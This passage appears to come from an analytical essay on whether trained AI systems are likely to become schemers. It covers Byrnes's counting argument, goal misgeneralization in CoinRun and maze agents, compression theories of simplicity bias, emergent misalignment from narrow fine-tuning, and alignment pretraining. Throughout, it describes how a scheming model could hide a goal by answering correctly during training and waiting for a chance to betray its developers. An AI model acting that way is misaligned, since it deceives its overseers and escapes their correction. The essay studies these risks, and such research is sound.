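In a later discussion of the essay, Steven Byrnes argued that the counting and simplicity arguments are the same. The list of other possible goals ("the goal is AARDVARK", "the goal is ABACUS" and so on) is much longer than the single entry "the goal is HELPFULNESS". Equivalently, "the goal is" is a shorter specification than "the goal is helpfulness", and a program that stops after "is" will take whatever random bits come next in memory as its goal. This is the free-bits argument applied to the contents of a goal slot.

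Byrnes also explained why the argument about goals might hold even though the argument about addition fails. A function that gives wrong sums will get some training problems wrong, unless all its errors are on problems outside the training data. But if a model understands its training and can plan well enough to scheme, then every long-term goal is compatible with the data, including "maximise blackness", because the best way to achieve any of them is to give the right answers for now. More examples of the same kind can't rule out any of these goals.

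He conceded that scheming takes extra machinery and more computation than honesty, since a schemer must track both the truth and its cover story. This makes schemers less likely among all possible models. But people who worry about powerful AI already assume a model that can plan and deceive, and such a model needs no extra machinery to scheme. He agreed that if this kind of scheming is not a realistic possibility for other reasons, counting provides negligible evidence of doom, and he was unsure how well it describes current language models.

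Made-up figures illustrate the effect of this assumption. Suppose the intended goal takes 20 bits to specify, so a simplicity prior over goals gives it a probability of about one in a million. Suppose also that the goals that would lead to scheming have a combined probability of 1 per cent, and that the data rule out all other goals. Schemers are then about 10,000 times as probable as the intended goal. If scheming also needs 20 bits of machinery that an honest model does not need, the probability of every schemer falls by a factor of about a million, and the intended goal becomes about 100 times as probable as all the schemers combined.

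Byrnes in effect assumes the machinery takes zero bits, while Belrose and Pope think scheming is difficult for networks to learn. Both sides could accept the same arithmetic. The first calculation also assumes that the intended goal takes 20 bits. If a capable model already has a concept of helpfulness and a short pointer is enough to make it a goal, the intended goal is much more likely. With a 10-bit pointer and zero bits for the machinery, the odds in favor of schemers fall to about 10 to 1.

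### What counting adds to simplicity

The reviewer Byrnes was answering had asked what counting adds once simplicity sets the weights. A lottery ticket probably loses because most tickets lose and all are equally likely to win. But if a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, we can estimate its bias even though almost every possible value is wrong, because the tosses make values near 0.6 far more probable than the rest.

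Another participant answered that one multiplies the number of candidates by their relative probability. This is correct, and it limits how much the number matters. A billion schemer-like goals with a combined probability of 1 per cent are no more of a threat than one such goal with the same probability. The number matters when the candidates have roughly equal weight, as the bank's 2^20 settings do. "Weighted sum" would be a safer name for the result than "counting argument", which several people in the thread disliked.

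The same participant claimed that under every reasonable measure, most of the probability lies on models that care about something other than human values. The reviewer asked why the reasoning didn't also rule out image classifiers, speech synthesis and assistants that follow instructions in languages missing from their instruction data, all of which generalise usefully. The reviewer thought "there are many ways to perform well in training" proves too much as a general objection to deep learning, but did not think this made advanced AI safe.

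I think the last criticism is right about the general slogan. It doesn't apply to Byrnes's narrower version, because an image classifier cannot recognise that it is in training and has no reason to give right answers as a means to something else.

In May 2026, *counting arguments in ai safety* compared a count of goals to a map projection. Greenland looks nearly as large as Africa on a Mercator map, and friendly goals may likewise look more or less common than they are once we reduce a complicated mind to a point in a space of goals. The post's author declined to assign probabilities to the goals of a future superintelligence before knowing how its developers would train it. A commenter objected that people's bets reveal such probabilities. Anyone who would risk one cent to win a billion dollars if superintelligence doesn't kill everyone, the commenter argued, must give survival at least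 some probability. The author accepted this, but said the bets to refuse were those closer to even odds.

The commenter also used the count in a larger estimate. Starting from a model that had learned from human text, instead of from random weights, might raise the chance of a friendly superintelligence from almost nothing to around 20 per cent, and later training might raise it to perhaps 50. The commenter made up these figures on the spot, but the count plays only a small part in the estimate. Almost all the change in probability comes from the details of training, so someone who accepted the same starting point but disagreed about those details could end up anywhere from very optimistic to very pessimistic.

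Carlsmith pointed out that counting and simplicity arguments both ignore the path SGD takes, and that Belrose and Pope had left out two arguments for scheming that depend on it. In the first, a model picks up a proxy goal early in training and later understands enough about its situation to see that good behaviour would protect that goal. In the second, SGD moves the model from its current goal to the nearest one that earns maximum reward, and schemer-like goals are common enough that one of them may be the nearest.

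In the story about proxies, it matters a great deal whether the model's goal forms before or after the model can scheme. Before the model can scheme, a wrong goal produces wrong outputs in any training case where it conflicts with the intended goal, and SGD can correct it. Once the model can scheme, it may give the right output in those cases too, and then SGD no longer corrects the goal. Byrnes's claim that any goal fits the data therefore applies only from that point on. If the goal has largely formed by then, it will depend on which simple rule the network learned earlier from among those that fitted its examples.

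## Which rule trained networks adopt when the data fit several

Experimenters can find out which rule a network learns by training it on data that two rules fit equally well, then testing it on inputs where the rules disagree. The best-known experiment of this kind used a video game. More recent ones use language models, whose earlier training strongly affects which rules are easy for them to learn.

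### A coin at the end of the level

In the platform game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights over many games to make rewarded behaviour more likely. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

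When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels. A program that only made random moves to the right got it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin often lies on the way. The agent's small advantage may come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava.

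The agent might have learned "go right" or "go to the end wall", since both fit its behaviour. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. It kept going right all 114 times it got there. But the network also has a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward and helps guide training. Its estimate was highest just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to it. So the same training levels produced two different proxies in one system.

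"Go right" looks simpler than the intended rule because an agent can follow it without recognising a coin. Langosco and colleagues say it appears easier to learn, but they didn't measure the description length of either rule. The result is consistent with a network adopting a simpler proxy, but it doesn't show that simplicity was the cause.

They then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in 2 per cent of levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, greatly reduced how often the agent ran past the coin, and doing it in more levels reduced this further. An enormous number of wrong rules still fitted the training levels, such as "go right, except in these 2,000 levels", but the agent learned something close to the intended rule, which was probably now the simplest one that fitted well.

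*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the surprising result that scattering coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of each training level was enough for the agent to learn to find them anywhere in a level. The same approach worked less well in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues enlarged the region where the cheese could appear, but the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

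### How many exceptions are enough

In the earlier calculation, a single labelled example ruled out "copy the first bit" because the learner had to fit every example. Reinforcement learning instead maximises average reward. Suppose the most an agent can earn in a level is 1, and the proxy fails in 1 per cent of the levels. An agent that always follows the proxy then loses at most 0.01 in average reward, and training may never get close enough to the maximum to remove that loss.

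Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that a policy that follows the proxy can count as good enough if the share of levels that expose the proxy is no larger than the shortfall in reward that training tolerates. The theorem establishes only that such a policy exists, so they also trained agents in three kinds of maze and varied the share of exposing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. The agents followed the proxy until the share reached about 10 per cent in two of the mazes and 1 per cent in the third. The 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun therefore does not apply to every environment.

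The paper also tests a way to give rare exceptions more weight in training. Regret is the difference between the reward an agent gets in a level and the most any agent could get there. An agent that follows a proxy has high regret in exactly the levels that expose the proxy, so a program that keeps selecting high-regret levels will show the agent more of them, even if nobody has identified the proxy. The strongest version calculated regret exactly and made edited copies of the selected levels. It was highly resistant to the proxy in all three mazes at every non-zero share tested. When the same method had to estimate regret from the agent's past scores, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complicated maze.

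This is a practical way to supply the missing bits, but it requires a way to generate unusual levels and a correct reward in them. It also detects a wrong goal only through poor performance, so the program would find no regret in an agent that collected every coin in training for the sake of some other goal. None of the game-playing agents could do this, which made their mistakes easy to expose.

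### Shape, colour and the order of training

In CoinRun, one of the two rules at least looks simpler. The simpler rule is harder to identify when an agent trained to reach a yellow line must choose between a yellow gem and a red line, because "reach yellow things" and "reach lines" are about equally short in English. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent went to the yellow gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked its way.

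Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices with 108 agents. They trained 12 agents to reach a single type of object in a maze, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. They made the other 96 by training copies of these agents on a second object. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some of which had a new colour or shape. For each pair, they recorded which object the agent reached first in each of 100 mazes.

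These choices were far from random, even though the training data did not constrain them. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, much like a chess player's rating. For 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem, although both studies used convolutional networks in mazes. Someone counting the rules that are equally short in English would not have predicted either result.

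The first object an agent learned to reach also affected its later choices. Brown and Young model this by giving each feature a value and summing the values of an object's features. Training raises the values of the goal's features until they add up to a fixed level. The table uses a simplified version in which all features are equally easy to learn, every value starts at zero, and the fixed level is 4.

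| Training | Red | Black | Cross | Red cross in total | Black cross in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

In the second row, red and cross each have a value of 2 after the first stage. A black cross therefore starts the second stage with a total of 2, and training adds 1 each to black and cross. The agent still values the red cross more, although its most recent training rewarded only the black one. In the real agents, old values also persisted, shared features gained value, and new features gained less than they would have otherwise.

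The full model has 57 parameters shared across 298 agents (the original 108 and 190 trained with a second object in view). When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it still predicted the choices of agents trained in two. A version that left out the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order had a smaller effect overall than readers might infer from the table.

These results give some support to the worry that a goal learned early might survive later training. But the old object was usually absent in the second stage, so nothing penalised the old preference. The experiment doesn't show that a goal would survive training that conflicted with it, or that an agent would act to protect one. It also used only one network design and trained each agent only once.

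### When a longer rule is worth learning

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of how the amount of data affects which rule a network learns. Suppose someone can see N pictures and we want to send them the labels. We could send a rule for predicting the labels, followed by whatever information they need to correct its predictions. The total cost in bits is

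L + N × ℓ,

where L is the description length of the rule and ℓ is the average number of bits per label needed for the corrections. The theory predicts that a network will learn the rule with the lowest total cost.

A shortcut has a small L but a larger ℓ. A longer, more accurate rule becomes cheaper once N exceeds

(extra bits in the longer rule) / (bits it saves on each label).

Suppose the intended rule is always right but takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut. The number of examples needed before the intended rule is favored depends on how often the shortcut is right.

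| Shortcut is right on | Correction cost per label | Examples before the intended rule is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.81 bits | about 1,230 |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | about 2,130 |
| 98% | 0.14 bits | about 7,070 |
| 99.9% | 0.011 bits | about 87,700 |
| 100% | 0 | never |

The last row resembles the original CoinRun, where more levels of the same kind would never have favoured the coin. The formula concerns labelled examples, so it can't give the exact share of randomly placed coins an agent needs. But it explains why the same small percentage of exceptions could be enough in a large training set and not in a small one.

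Marty and colleagues tested the theory on small networks trained to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. In one experiment, the digit's colour matched the right answer 75 per cent of the time, while its shape always did. The networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and on shape when trained on more. The colour rule was simpler than the intended one, but it was sometimes wrong, so more data of the same kind corrected it.

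In another experiment, more data made the results worse. The experimenters flipped 15 per cent of the labels, so a rule based on shape could be right at most 85 per cent of the time. Colour alone was useless because it had opposite meanings in two equally common groups of pictures. But each picture also carried a small watermark, which was one of 50 patterns used only in its group. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the group and then use the colour to work out the label.

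Networks used shape, as a designer would want, when they had a moderate amount of data, but switched to the watermarks and colours when they had a large amount. This second rule was much longer than the intended one and would fail on pictures with new watermarks. A preference for simplicity favoured the intended rule only until there was enough data to justify the longer one.

Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, but the networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change. Marty and colleagues estimated L from how much extra error a network makes while learning a feature, so "simple" here means "quick for this kind of network to learn". This measure is useful for predicting training, but the experiment doesn't test whether description length itself would work equally well. The networks were also image classifiers,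 which cannot scheme.

### Fine-tuning a model that already knows a great deal

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained language model further on a much smaller set of examples, starting from weights that already contain a great deal of structure. Marty and colleagues suggest that this structure makes some complicated rules easy to learn. A full definition of harmful advice would be very long, but if a pretrained network already distinguishes harmful advice from good advice, a small change to its weights might be enough to make it give the harmful kind.

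For fine-tuning, a better approximation to the prior than 2^-K(f) would therefore replace K(f) with the number of extra bits needed to specify f given the pretrained network. Nobody can calculate this number for a real model, but experiments can show which of two rules the model tends to learn.

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered an example by accident. They fine-tuned language models to write insecure code, and the models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) that other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, and even with unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

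At least two rules fit data of this kind. The narrow rule is to write insecure code when asked for code and otherwise behave as before. The broad rule is to behave badly in general. Both rules would be very long in a language that had to define good and bad behaviour from scratch. For a pretrained model, the broad rule may be shorter, because it doesn't need a condition that limits the bad behaviour to code.

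The size of the effect varies widely. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. The researchers then took a pattern of internal activity associated with honesty from the original model and added it to the fine-tuned one, which lowered the rate to 24.2 or 20.8 per cent, depending on the method. The fine-tuned model evidently still used much of the original's internal structure.

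At the other extreme, Li and colleagues report a rate of only 4.48 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in just 2 of 12 open-source models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The Llama result shows that 200 billion parameters is not a firm lower limit, and the choice of fine-tuning data may account for some of the difference. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the measured rate changed substantially when researchers rescored the same answers with a different judge or threshold. The usual measure also doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

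### How far the bad behaviour spreads

Li and colleagues tested whether the spread is predictable. They fine-tuned several models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, giving 12 combinations of model and data. They collected 822 questions from real chatbot users that a model could answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they recorded each model's internal activity on these questions and measured how far it was from the average activity on the training questions. After fine-tuning, another language model scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 100.

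The fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers the more a question resembled the training data, as measured in the representation they had acquired before fine-tuning. The average rank correlation between harmfulness and distance from the training data was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance increased. For the original models, it was only −0.07. On this evidence, fine-tuning taught the models neither of the two rules above.

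The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well one can predict a single answer. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the noise, and reported the layer of each network with the strongest correlation. Open-ended questions also tended to be closer to the three sets of bad advice, so part of the pattern for those sets may reflect how open-ended the questions are. They found no such tendency for insecure code, so that explanation doesn't apply to it.

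Changing only the format of the training data reduced the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5 per cent across the models and datasets that Li and colleagues tested. For example, they rewrote medical advice as code and insecure code as advice.

Different kinds of harmful training data can have different effects inside a model, so the popular explanation of emergent misalignment, that the model takes on an evil persona it learned to imitate in pretraining, seems incomplete. In one model, the internal patterns associated with misalignment after medical and financial training had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical, but the similarity between the patterns for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own pattern cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48 to 1.30 per cent, while removing the insecure-code model's pattern from the medical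 model raised the rate to 15.28 per cent.

Several broad rules may therefore fit narrow harmful data, and the format helps determine which one a model learns. Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models only instructed to be evil. Distance from the training data predicted harmfulness much less consistently in the instructed models. The correlation averaged −0.08 but ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across four models, so this comparison is weaker evidence against the persona account than the average suggests.

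### The narrow solution and the broad one

Anna Soligo and colleagues, cited by Li and colleagues, argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than narrow misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for narrower solutions by varying the learning schedule in one fine-tuning task. They found no strong run that behaved better on general questions while fitting the training data at least as well. This suggests that gradient descent favours the broad solution among those that fit the data closely. A narrow solution may still exist, because changing the schedule explores only a small part of the possible weight settings.

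They also found that a model's internal activity on a test question before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. This held for both the pretrained model and the version its developers had trained to follow instructions. So, as in the work of Li and colleagues, much of what determined the spread was already present before training on the harmful examples.

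*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* adds that models master the narrow task before they become broadly misaligned. Stopping early usually avoided the misalignment and kept more than 90 per cent of task performance. This result is compatible with the failed search for a narrow solution, because the early-stopped models may not fit the training data quite as closely. Either they had learned something like the narrow rule, or they had moved only part of the way towards the broad one, and performance figures alone can't distinguish the two.

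Researchers can also overlook a rule that fits their data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover from emergent misalignment after only a few good examples. The researchers traced most of this quick recovery to differences in response length. Once they evened out the lengths without changing the meaning, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Response length may have been a shortcut, as the coin's position was in CoinRun, although the researchers had not meant to create one.

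If the broad solution is simpler for a pretrained model, then in emergent misalignment the simplest rule that fits the data is worse than the expected one. The same tendency could help a developer whose training examples show good behaviour, since that behaviour might also spread to other situations. But these experiments provide little evidence about schemers, because the fine-tuning directly taught the models to give bad answers, and a schemer would pass the tests that revealed the misalignment.

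### Adding text about well-behaved AI

If pretraining determines which rules are easy to learn later, developers could try changing how they pretrain models. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI systems. Adding artificial documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while adding ones about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training reduced these effects but did not remove them.

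If we treat the scores as probabilities, the odds of a misaligned answer fell by a factor of about eight. Under a simplicity prior, that is equivalent to making the description of misaligned behaviour three bits longer relative to that of aligned behaviour. The scores were measured before the later training, and the lasting effect was smaller. Still, the experiment deliberately changed the starting point for fine-tuning without changing the network's architecture.

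The models learned to give the intended kind of answer more often, but different rules could produce the same answers. Most text about a helpful AI system fits both a character that is sincerely helpful and one that is waiting for an opportunity to betray its developers. Text that fits both equally well doesn't change the odds between them. Stories in which an AI system passes up many good opportunities for betrayal over many years would favour the sincere character, but they could not rule out a character that waits for a situation no document describes.
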